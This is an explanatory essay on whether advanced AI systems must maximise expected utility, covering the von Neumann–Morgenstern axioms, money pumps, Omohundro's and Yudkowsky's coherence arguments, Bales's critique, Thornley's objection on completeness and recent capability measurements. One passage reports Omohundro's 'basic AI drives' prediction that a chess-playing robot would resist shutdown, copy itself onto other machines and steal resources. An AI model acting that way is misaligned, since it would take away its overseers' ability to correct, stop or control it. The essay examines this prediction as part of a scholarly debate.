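# Must advanced AI systems maximise expected utility? What coherence arguments show about systems not yet built

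## What expected utility theory says, and what it would mean for an AI system to need it

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose between options whose outcomes are uncertain. Its rule is to take the option whose possible outcomes are best on average, weighted by probability. Philosophers mostly study the theory as a standard of rational choice, while economists have also used it to describe and predict what people do. Since about 2007, researchers concerned with risks from AI have used it to forecast how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that if an agent's choices do not fit the theory, someone can lead it through a series of trades in which it loses something and gains nothing. They also argue that highly capable AI systems will not fall for such trades, and so will behave as the theory prescribes. Such arguments are called coherence arguments.

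Coherence arguments are attractive partly because they seem to apply without any knowledge of how a future AI system works inside or what it is after. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales carefully states the reasoning and then argues that it fails. Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from this paper. Whether he is right depends on what expected utility theory consists of, and on what "must" means in the claim that an advanced AI system must maximise expected utility.

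### From a coin bet to a formula

Bales begins with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the bet has an expected monetary value of £3. If money were all that mattered, it would be a good bet to take.

But money is a poor measure of what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. On average the ticket returns more than its price, yet it makes sense for a rich man to buy it and not for a pauper, because each extra ducat matters less to someone who already has plenty. So the theory replaces money with *utility*, a number for each outcome that represents how strongly the agent favours it.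 Suppose a traveller's last £4 is her bus fare. She might assign a utility of 6 to winning the coin bet, −9 to losing it, and 0 to declining it. Her expected utility from betting is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−9) = −1.5, which is less than 0, so she should decline the bet even though its expected value in money is still £3.

Outside a casino people rarely know the true chances either. Bales therefore works with *credences*, which are probabilities that represent the agent's degrees of belief. With credences and utilities in hand, the expected utility of an act *a* is

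$$EU(a) = \sum_{s \in S} Cr(s)\,U(s_a)$$

where *S* is the set of ways the world might be, *Cr(s)* is the agent's credence in the state *s*, and *U(sₐ)* is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. The traveller has two states to consider, heads and tails. Bales notes in passing that it is a substantial assumption to talk of an AI system's credences at all. He makes it anyway, and so do most people in this debate.

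A *lottery* is an option described only by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Leaving home without an umbrella is a lottery in this sense, with, say, a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet.

### Four conditions on preferences

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from an agent's preferences between lotteries, provided that those preferences meet four conditions, called *axioms*. Bales defines preferring A to B as being disposed to choose A when both are on offer. This lets him discuss a machine's preferences without settling whether it has desires.

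A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means that it prefers A or is indifferent. The lottery *p*A + (1 − *p*)C yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise. The axioms are as follows.

- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Someone with job offers in Leeds and Lisbon either prefers one of them or finds them exactly equal. If they are exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in Lisbon ought to decide the matter. A person who still has no preference after the raise was never indifferent; her preferences have a gap in them.
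- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who would rather have tea than coffee, and coffee than cocoa, would rather have tea than cocoa.
- *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities *p* and *q*, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ B ≻ *q*A + (1 − *q*)C. A commuter likes a quick ride to work better than a slow walk, and a slow walk better than a stay in hospital. If she satisfies continuity, she will cycle when an accident is unlikely enough and walk when it is likely enough. A commuter who refuses to accept any risk of hospital, however tiny, to save ten minutes violates it.
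- *Independence*: if A ≻ B, then *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≻ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C, for every C and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1. A diner prefers the fish to the lamb. The waiter warns her of a 30% chance that the kitchen has run out of both, in which case she will get soup. She should still order the fish, because the soup arrives with the same probability whatever she orders.

According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *U* such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. Decision theorists call this kind of result a *representation theorem*, because the utilities are a compact summary of preferences the agent already has.

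An agent's utilities can be derived from its preferences over gambles. Its best outcome is assigned a utility of 1 and its worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. Continuity, together with the other axioms, guarantees that such a *p* exists. By independence, replacing each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble doesn't change how the agent ranks the lottery. After all the replacements, the lottery is a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and its overall probability of yielding the best is its expected utility. An agent that satisfies the axioms therefore always chooses a lottery with the highest expected utility available.

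The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If *U* represents the agent's preferences, so does *xU* + *y* for any positive *x* and any *y*, and no other function does. Temperature scales are similar: Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the size of a degree and in the zero point, but describe the same weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia's umbrella example shows what is arbitrary and what isn't. A walker thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. She can take her umbrella, which will keep her dry but give her something to carry, or leave it and have her hands free, whether she ends up wet or dry. The middle row of the table, which is not in the Encyclopedia's example, doubles each utility in the top row and adds three.

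| Utilities | Wet | Dry, carrying | Dry, hands free | Expected utility of taking it | Expected utility of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Doubled, plus 3 | 3 | 13 | 23 | 13 | 11 |
| Same order, new spacing | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4.4 |

Doubling the utilities and adding three doesn't change the advice to take the umbrella. The bottom row keeps the three outcomes in the same order but changes the spacing between them, and the walker should now leave the umbrella behind. In the original row, staying dry with an umbrella is halfway between the worst and best outcomes, so she would need at least a 50% chance of the best outcome to give it up. In the bottom row it is a third of the way up, so a one-in-three chance is enough, and the actual chance of a dry walk is 40%. The relative spacing of utilities therefore shows how an agent trades off risks, but the size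 of a utility has no meaning by itself. For the same reason, it means nothing to call one system's utility of 10 larger than another system's utility of 5.

### Three pence poorer

The theorem alone doesn't give an agent a reason to satisfy the axioms. People often argue that an agent should satisfy them because violating them can expose it to a *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together are certain to leave it worse off.

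Suppose an agent prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots, in each case strongly enough to pay a penny for the exchange. It starts with an apple. A trader offers it a banana for the apple and a penny, then a carrot for the banana and a penny, and finally the original apple for the carrot and a penny. The agent accepts each offer because it prefers what it gets to what it gives up. It ends up with the apple it started with and three pence less, and the trader can repeat the trades.

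The agent has lost by its own standards, since it would rather have an apple and three pence than an apple alone. Its three trades are a *dominated strategy*, because it could have refused to trade, which would have been better in one respect and worse in none. An agent with transitive preferences cannot end up here. If it likes carrots at least as much as bananas, and bananas at least as much as apples, then it likes carrots at least as much as apples and will not pay to swap a carrot for an apple.

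*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), by the research group AI Impacts, gives a version of the argument that uses apples, pears and quinces. If money can buy fruit, losing money matters even to an agent that only cares about fruit, because it could have bought more fruit with what it lost.

The money pump works only if somebody offers the right trades in the right order and the agent accepts each one on its merits, without noticing where the sequence is heading. People disagree about how often an AI system would meet these conditions, and about whether there is a money pump for each of the other three axioms.

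### Four things "must" can mean

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI system to buy parts when prices and delivery dates are uncertain, and someone says that a good enough version of this system must maximise expected utility. She could be making at least four different claims.

She might mean that the system *computes* expected utilities. It has internal credences and utilities, multiplies them, adds up the products and picks the purchase with the highest total. In principle, one could test this claim by examining the system's internal mechanism. Bales sets this reading aside because he wants to predict what AI systems do, and the prediction is the same whether or not they do this arithmetic.

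She might mean that the system acts *as if* it did this. Its purchases fit some utility function and some set of credences, however it chooses them. A neural network made up of thousands of learned habits could meet this condition without containing any number recognisable as a utility. A representation theorem proves only this as-if claim. The claim is weaker than one about what the system computes internally, but it still restricts behaviour severely, because the axioms cover *all* pairs of lotteries, including ones that no buyer of machine parts will ever face.

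A more modest reading is that the system *approximates* an expected utility maximiser in the situations it meets. Bales suggests that an AI system might behave as if it maximised expected utility only in the situations it is most likely to encounter, or only where others are most likely to take advantage of it. The buyer could make consistent choices about steel and ball bearings but inconsistent choices between paintings, and nobody would find out because nobody would ever sell it a painting.

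Finally, she might mean that a *sound design ought to* maximise expected utility, which is a standard for engineers and implies no forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out that the theory wrongly predicts people's decisions in many real situations, but that this does not settle whether people should follow it. A companion entry on the theory's competitors, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing suitable means to one's ends. The same entry lists four challenges to the idea that all rational preferences fit the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison with one another, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Resistance to comparison challenges completeness, and aversion to risk challenges independence. Both are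 also raised as objections in the debate about AI.

These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence against one may not count against the others. If a researcher looked through a model's weights and found nothing like a utility function, she would have refuted only the computing claim. If she caught the model paying to trade its way round the fruit cycle, she would have a counterexample to the as-if claim (unless an apple at noon and an apple at one o'clock count as different outcomes, but drawing such distinctions threatens to make any behaviour fit). The approximation claim could survive even a clear counterexample if the model rarely falls into such cycles. A designer could take the same counterexample as proof that the model needs fixing.

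The view that capable agents will act as expected utility maximisers is an as-if claim in its bold form, but its more careful defenders prefer a guarded form, which is an approximation claim. Some people reject the as-if claim because they think an agent can leave some options unranked without loss, and so doesn't need to satisfy completeness. Others reject it because they think an agent can violate independence without loss by treating risk differently. Both groups must also reject the design claim, at least as a requirement on every sound system. Critics who call the conclusion empty accept the as-if claim but argue that nobody can predict anything from it without knowing the agent's goals. Those who treat coherence as a pressure that involves trade-offs defend some version of the approximation claim and argue about how close the approximation will be. Experiments on whether present AI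 systems grow more coherent also bear on the approximation claim, since experimenters can only sample a system's choices. The as-if and approximation claims are forecasts, so they raise the problem of what anyone can learn from a general theory about systems nobody has observed, a problem that hardly affects the design claim.

### What counts as advanced, and whether anyone has seen it

The forecast is about "advanced" systems, which is a loose term. Bales writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI systems at least as cognitively capable as humans. He then relaxes this to include systems that can carry out creative, scientific, economic, political and military tasks in a way even roughly comparable to humans. Such systems were still hypothetical when he wrote in 2023. The expert surveys he cites gave even odds of human-level AI by about 2060, though he advised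 against leaning heavily on them. Some other writers mean superintelligence, systems far beyond any human, and no such system exists yet. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects statements from some of the most alarmed people in the field, and even they think the decisive jump in capability is still to come. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027.

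Under Bales's relaxed definition, the matter is much less clear than it was in 2023. The evaluation nonprofit METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model is likely to complete half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a warning that METR's tasks cannot give reliable values above that. The tasks are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. METR cautions that the human times come from people with little background on the task, closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the growth rate barely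 changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Results from ordinary work look weaker. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The models and tasks differ from METR's, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they hand over as the agents improved. Still, completing fewer than half of tasks that take a few hours is far short of a 16-hour horizon. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from similar data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research,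 and that the gap is widening. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead the institute's capabilities index, on the institute's own work. None met the standard it sets for employees.

The latest METR results suggest that AI models still fall short on open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports results on longer and more open-ended tasks than before. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. There is a similar division at Anthropic.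 After eleven weeks there, METR estimated that the company now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Staff told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants and that fully autonomous work is the smaller part of what the models contribute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

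The premise that nobody has observed an advanced system still holds in late 2026, mainly because Bales's list of abilities is long. No one has shown a system that roughly matches people across scientific, economic, political and military judgement. But some systems already match or beat skilled people at well-specified programming tasks, and researchers can give these systems choices and test whether their answers obey the axioms.

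## The view that capable agents will act as expected utility maximisers

The forecast goes back to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who ran an AI company called Self-Aware Systems. At a conference in San Francisco in September 2007, he argued that an AI system able to rewrite its own code would, after many rounds of improvement, become an agent that maximises expected utility. He thought this would happen whether engineers began with neural networks, evolutionary algorithms or theorem provers (Omohundro, 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*).

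### Repairs that pay for themselves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with axioms, conditions that a rational agent should accept. Omohundro thought it was hard to show that an AI system with a long and complicated history will obey any particular list of conditions, and much more convincing to show that the system loses something by disobeying them. So he recast the axioms in terms of *vulnerabilities*, features that make a system use up resources with no benefit by its own standards. By resources he meant space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work). Every computation and physical action uses them, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them.

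One of his examples has a cycle of preferences like the one in the fruit example, but no trader. A driver who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley drives around the bay and ends up where he started, having used up fuel and time.

Omohundro also remembered a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Had the species evolved among such bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more offspring, but natural selection only weeds out irrational behaviour in situations that animals actually meet. Omohundro (2009) points out in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, that markets have a similar limit, because competitors only put pressure on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. A self-improving system could inspect its own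 design for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, and it would have a reason to remove each one, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

That proviso matters because the system would end up fully coherent if repairs took no resources. If they do take resources, it will stop when the next repair would use more than it saves. Critics who treat coherence as a pressure that takes resources to satisfy think this could happen early.

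Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to write down their goals as an explicit utility function and protect it, which is the computing claim. He gives the example of a robot that must divide its time between chess and draughts. If its goals are buried in its code, a later modification might change them by accident, and all its future behaviour would then be bad, judged by its present goals. This is a separate argument about what a system needs to modify itself safely, and someone can reject it and still accept the as-if claim.

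### A hospital with $100 million to spend

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, gave the argument the form in which most people now meet it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) opens with a sceptic's question about why a formula from economics textbooks should describe an advanced AI when nobody has seen one. Yudkowsky answers by starting from plainly wasteful behaviour and showing that an agent which avoids the waste will appear to follow the formula. He later argued with the AI researcher Richard Ngo about how much can be learned from theory about AI that nobody has seen.

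Yudkowsky's main example comes from a psychology experiment published in 2000. The subjects read about Robert, a hospital administrator who can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or use the money for other things, like better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. Most of them were angry with Robert for even considering the question. But better equipment presumably saves lives too. Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and a long list of options, and assumes that he wants to save as many lives as possible and doesn't care about money. Three of the options are below, with the cost per life saved.

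| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene training for nurses | $10,000 | 100 (expected) | $100 |
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| Johnny's transplant | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines that would each have saved three people, he is paying $1,000,000 for a life in one department while refusing to pay $33,000 for a life in another. If he cancelled the transplant and bought the machines, he would spend the same amount and save 30 lives instead of one.

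The same reasoning works for the whole budget. Suppose everything Robert funds costs at most some price per life, say $500,000, and everything he rejects costs at least that much. If he moves $1,000,000 from something he funds to something he rejects, he gives up at least two lives and gains at most two, so the move cannot help. If there is no such price, then something he funds costs more per life than something he rejects, and he can save more people by moving money from the first to the second. So Robert saves as many lives as he can only if he spends as though every life had the same price.

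This assumes that Robert can buy each option in small amounts. Yudkowsky admits that real options come in larger units. A $200 million programme might save 100,000 people at $2,000 each, but Robert would have to pass it up if it exceeded his budget. With $4 million left, he might have to spend it on saving 8 people when $5 million would have saved 15. But an administrator who deliberately priced lives at $500,000 would face the same limits and buy the same things.

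The hospital is a better argument than the fruit trader for many purposes, because nobody tricks Robert or profits from his mistake. He can't protect himself by refusing to trade, since he has to divide the budget somehow and a bad division kills people. The example therefore avoids the objection to money pumps that an AI system will rarely meet a swindler and can refuse to deal with one. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about simple trading cycles. Even if the lost penny has only moved to another pocket, nobody gets back the time spent on the swaps.

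Omohundro had described the same logic as a principle of design. If extra space would benefit a body more in the heart than in the lungs, the heart should be bigger and the lungs smaller, until a little more space would help equally in either. He applied this "resource balance principle" to memory and processors too. An AI system with limited computing time faces the same kind of choice as Robert whenever it decides what to work on.

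Robert's choices in the hospital case don't show that he has a price for a life in mind. If everything he accepts costs under $500,000 per life and everything he rejects costs over $600,000, then a value of $510,000 per life describes his behaviour as well as one of $590,000. He may find it obscene to put a price on a life, and just move spending around until he can't find a way to save anyone else. The claim is only that he chooses as if he had set a price, and it covers only the options on his list.

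Robert need not count all lives equally for this argument to apply. He may think that saving one ten-year-old is worth as much as saving five people of seventy. He is then no longer trying to maximise the number of lives saved, but he can still waste lives. Suppose he gives up eight old people to save two children, and elsewhere twice gives up one child to save two old people. The same number of children survive as if he had made no exchanges, but four more old people die. However he values a child's life compared with an old person's, he would have done better to make none of these exchanges. Yudkowsky generalises that if an agent never throws away anything it wants, an observer can find rates at which it trades each thing it values for every other, and "utility" is just a convenient unit for stating those rates.

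The reasoning shows that some set of rates will fit the choices of an agent that wastes nothing. It doesn't show that the agent must have settled the rates in advance, or that it has a preference between every pair of options. Critics later exploit this weakness, and people who defend preferential gaps deny that the agent needs a preference between every pair.

### Adding chance

Robert's list already includes an average, since the hygiene training saves an *expected* 100 lives. Someone could accept the argument so far and still ask why an agent should multiply the value of an outcome by its probability. Yudkowsky answers with more examples of waste.

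Suppose an agent gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails a weight of 0.7. Someone offers it 0.8 of an apple on heads and 0.8 of an apple on tails, in exchange for one apple. By the agent's reckoning the offer is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts, and is certain to lose a fifth of an apple. If its weights for all the possible outcomes add up to only 0.9, it goes wrong in the other direction. It will refuse to swap one apple for a guaranteed 1.1 apples, because it values them at 0.99. Only weights that add up to 1 avoid both mistakes. (The second loss, like Robert's, needs no swindler. The agent has turned down a gift.)

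To defend the independence axiom, Yudkowsky uses a version of the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in people's choices between gambles. When experimenters offer people either $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, most take the certain million. When they offer a separate group either a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, most go for the $5 million. No one person can have both preferences and fit expected utility theory. Let getting nothing have a utility of 0. Then the preferences require

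$$U(\$1\text{m}) > 0.9\,U(\$5\text{m}) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5\,U(\$1\text{m}) < 0.45\,U(\$5\text{m})$$

and doubling both sides of the second inequality contradicts the first. The second choice is the first choice with a coin toss in front of it: on heads the person gets nothing, and on tails she gets whichever gamble she picked. According to independence, the coin should make no difference to her pick.

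Yudkowsky turns the inconsistency into a loss as follows.

1. A switch is set to A, which stands for the certain million. The other setting, B, stands for the 90% chance of $5 million. In a minute someone will toss a coin, and the person will get her gamble only if it lands tails.
2. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million. She prefers B and pays a penny to move the switch.
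3. The coin lands tails. Now A is a certain million again. She prefers it, and pays another penny to move the switch back.

She is two pence poorer, and the switch is back where it started. If the coin had landed heads, she would have paid one penny and won nothing. Either way, she would have done better to leave the switch alone. The loss depends on her choosing afresh after the toss, without regard to the earlier stage. People who defend other attitudes to risk say she doesn't have to choose that way.

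Yudkowsky says in a footnote that these demonstrations are intuitive reasons to think a theorem ought to exist, not proofs. He believes the real argument for the step from avoiding waste to weighting by probabilities is the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald, which he says he can't reduce to a simple demonstration. Roughly, the theorem shows that any rule for choosing an action based on what one observes either matches the behaviour of someone who starts with some set of probabilities and updates them on the evidence, or is dominated by a rule that does.

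Much of his confidence comes from the number of theorems that start from different points and arrive at probabilities and utilities. He knows of no rival theory with nearly as many theorems behind it. This is a decent reason to treat expected utility as the default guess, but a weaker reason to think that no better theory exists, because people have looked much harder for theorems in favour of expected utility than for theorems in favour of its rivals.

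### Coherent as far as anyone can tell

An agent with incoherent preferences may waste resources, but that alone doesn't explain why an advanced AI system would stop doing so. The fullest explanation is in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital that Bales attributes to Yudkowsky and dates to 2015. It describes an agent whose circular preferences between cities cost it $150 in taxi fares. The agent or its programmers may notice the loss and change its behaviour. If the agent learns by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards), training will tend to strengthen habits that keep the $150. Nobody needs to know the transitivity axiom or object to the taxi rides as irrational, as long as someone notices the lost money or the loss affects training.

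This makes the forecast less dependent on Omohundro's self-inspecting machine, because a system that cannot change its own code still has engineers who want it to work.

Perfect coherence would take more computing power than any real system has, so Yudkowsky does not conclude that advanced systems will be perfectly coherent. In his example, an agent is asked how likely a theorem is to be true, and then how likely it is that both the theorem and a lemma, a smaller result that helps to prove it, are true. The second answer should never be higher than the first, because both can be true only if the theorem is. But when the agent hears the lemma, it may see how the proof could go and give a higher number. Its two answers would then be inconsistent, although it never held both opinions at the same moment.

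So he claims only that people will not be able to predict any large violation of coherence by a highly optimised agent. The agent has the computing power to foresee any mistake that is simple enough for people to foresee. A mistake large enough for people to care about probably also harms the agent enough to be worth fixing.

Chess gives a rough idea of the difference. A club player watching the strongest chess program cannot predict its next bad move. The program's play is imperfect, and a stronger program might find errors in every game. But the club player cannot exploit those errors, and his best guess is that the next move will be a good one.

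The claim about observers is much weaker than the claim that a system satisfies the axioms everywhere. A system could violate the axioms in many places and still look coherent to people, as long as the violations were too hard to find, too small to matter or harmless to the system. A more capable AI might find violations that the system's engineers had missed, and exploit them to take money from the system. People may also discover that a system is less coherent than they thought, but they can't show that it has no violations just by failing to find any.

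The weaker claim still rules out some behaviour. If a researcher could work out on paper a series of trades that would make a highly optimised system lose a great deal, and the system kept accepting them, Yudkowsky would be wrong about that system.

Yudkowsky also lists ways in which the reasoning could fail. Some violations of coherence might do the agent no harm, so nobody would have a reason to remove them. A training process might produce great capability but reliably leave a particular kind of incoherence in place, though the agent would also have to tolerate it when examining itself. Engineers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on an enormous amount of hardware and then prevent it from improving itself. Or there might be something better than expected utility theory that humans have not yet thought of. In the Arbital article, he also raises a possible problem with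 the last step, from "we cannot find its mistakes" to "we should reason about it as if it were coherent". He knew of no relevant case where that step fails, but thought that one would leave a gap in the argument. He advised against any safety plan that would fail if advanced AI turned out to be incoherent, which people who attack the view as a dogma tend to leave out.

### Bales's three premises

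Bales compresses all of this into an argument with three premises.

- *Exploitability*: for each of the four axioms there is a money pump that works on agents that violate it.
- *Avoidance*: advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
- *Informativeness*: knowing that advanced AI will behave as if it maximises expected utility helps people make useful predictions about what it will do.

If violating any axiom makes an agent exploitable, and advanced AI is not exploitable, then advanced AI violates none of them. By the representation theorem, some utility function then fits its behaviour. Bales also requires the model of AI behaviour to be informative, because an accurate model would be of little use if it didn't help people know what to expect.

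To argue that advanced systems will avoid being exploitable, Bales relies on the amount of work that will go into making them capable. Engineers will keep improving them. Companies will keep and deploy the systems that perform best, and investors will fund the most successful ones. AI systems will also help, for instance by generating training data or discovering better training methods. If exploitability makes a system less competent, this effort should tend to reduce it. Bales chose this argument because he was unsure that systems would modify themselves in the way Omohundro expected.

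Only some of the argument can be settled by mathematics and logic. The representation theorem is pure mathematics, so no discovery about AI could overturn it, and coherence follows logically from exploitability and avoidance. The exploitability premise is partly mathematical and partly empirical. Anyone can check that a sequence of trades leaves an agent with certain preferences and trading habits poorer, but whether a real AI system would have those habits depends on the system. Bales also thinks that the premise fails for continuity. Someone like the commuter who accepts no risk of hospital, however tiny, will pay a penny to remove a risk of any size, which may be foolish but isn't a guaranteed loss.

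The claim that capable agents will avoid exploitable behaviour is entirely empirical. *AI prediction case study 5*, a LessWrong post on Omohundro's forecast, objects that although the theorem shows that an agent which isn't an expected utility maximiser can be exploited in certain circumstances, it does not directly follow that an AI system will be driven to become one. Omohundro himself granted that real agents can only be approximately rational, because working out the expected utility of every possible action takes too much computation. To get from the theorem to a forecast, one has to know how often violating the theorem's conditions would leave a system worse off, who would notice, and how hard the violation would be to fix.

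Bales's avoidance premise is also stronger than any claim in the Arbital article, and he acknowledges that Yudkowsky's views are more nuanced than the argument he reconstructs. Showing that advanced AI will be exploitable *somewhere* would refute the premise, but not the more guarded claim that people won't be able to predict where. However, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not guarantee that an agent which satisfies the axioms nearly everywhere will act nearly like a maximiser. Anyone who argues that advanced AI will approximately maximise expected utility therefore needs a further reason to think that small departures from the axioms have only small effects.

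The claim that AI systems will maximise expected utility is informative to a degree that depends partly on how many kinds of behaviour fit some utility function, and partly on what goals the systems will actually have. Omohundro's best-known predictions show how much the goals matter. He said that a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and try to steal resources, because it can win no more games once it is switched off and can win more with more resources. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He reaches these predictions by combining maximisation with a goal that has no natural stopping point, to win as many games as possible for as long as possible. Coherence arguments support only the assumption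 that the robot maximises, and we would have to know about the particular system to say what its goal is.

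## The view that an agent can leave some options unranked without loss

Bales's argument needs a money pump for each of the four axioms, and he thinks nobody has found one for continuity. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), objects to completeness instead. He argues that an agent can leave two options unranked, neither preferring one nor being indifferent between them, and never lose anything by it. Such an agent violates completeness, so no utility function fits its preferences. His objection may also weaken the case for the other axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends all four in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), but Thornley points out that Gustafsson assumes complete preferences in his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity.

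### What the theorems prove

Omohundro and Yudkowsky wrote as though mathematicians had already shown that an agent must either fit expected utility theory or waste something. Thornley went through the theorems that people cite for this claim and concluded that none of them shows it. He was looking for a proof that any agent that doesn't fit the theory will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. He leaves aside whether that situation would ever come up.

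| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | A utility function fits an agent's preferences between lotteries if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | Anything about losses |
| Savage's theorem | A similar equivalence with different axioms, which yields the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities | Anything about losses |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Another representation theorem of the same general kind | Anything about losses |
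| Dutch book arguments | A bettor can lead an agent into a guaranteed loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability, or it revises them in a non-standard way | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Anything about losses or preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, all above zero | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which the theorem assumes |

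In Yudkowsky's example of a Dutch book, an agent loses a fifth of an apple because its weights for heads and tails add up to more than 1. That loss isn't a reason to rank apples against wedding photographs.

The complete class theorem is a more serious candidate, because it is about dominated policies and because Yudkowsky relied on it most. An example shows where the theorem assumes completeness. A walker has to choose her clothes before she knows the weather. A raincoat has a utility of 10 in rain and 0 in sunshine, a T-shirt has 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, and a light jacket has 6 in both. We can plot each choice on a graph, with its utility in rain on one axis and its utility in sunshine on the other. To find probabilities that justify the jacket, we draw a straight line through its point that passes above the other two. The slope gives the probabilities. At even odds, for instance,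 the jacket has an expected utility of 6 and each of the others has 5.

This proof cannot start if the walker has a preferential gap between some of the outcomes, because no single scale of numbers captures her preferences. Without that scale, nobody can plot the points or draw the line. Thornley gave essentially this answer when a commenter pressed him on the theorem.

He also found a gap in Omohundro's derivation. The example of the driver circling San Francisco Bay shows that cycles of preference are wasteful, but an agent can violate transitivity without having a cycle if it prefers A to B and B to C but has no preference between A and C. Nobody can drive this agent in a circle just by offering it things it prefers. In a complete ordering, the only alternative to a cycle would be indifference between A and C, which a trader can exploit by adding a small payment to C so that the agent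 prefers it to A. If the agent has a preferential gap between A and C instead, it may still have no preference between them after the payment is added.

### Whether there are coherence theorems after all

Many commenters on Thornley's post thought its title was wrong. One drew a comparison with Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting system of a certain kind can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Some voting methods fall outside Arrow's assumptions, but no one concludes from this that there are no voting impossibility theorems. The commenter thought von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem was obviously relevant to coherence, and that Thornley should just say which assumption he rejected and why.

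Thornley replied that people may use the name "coherence theorem" however they like, but the argument about AI still needs a premise. He knows of no proof that every departure from expected utility theory exposes an agent to a dominated strategy. Plenty of theorems fit a looser definition, which covers any proof that agents with certain properties also have certain others, but they don't show that advanced AI will maximise expected utility.

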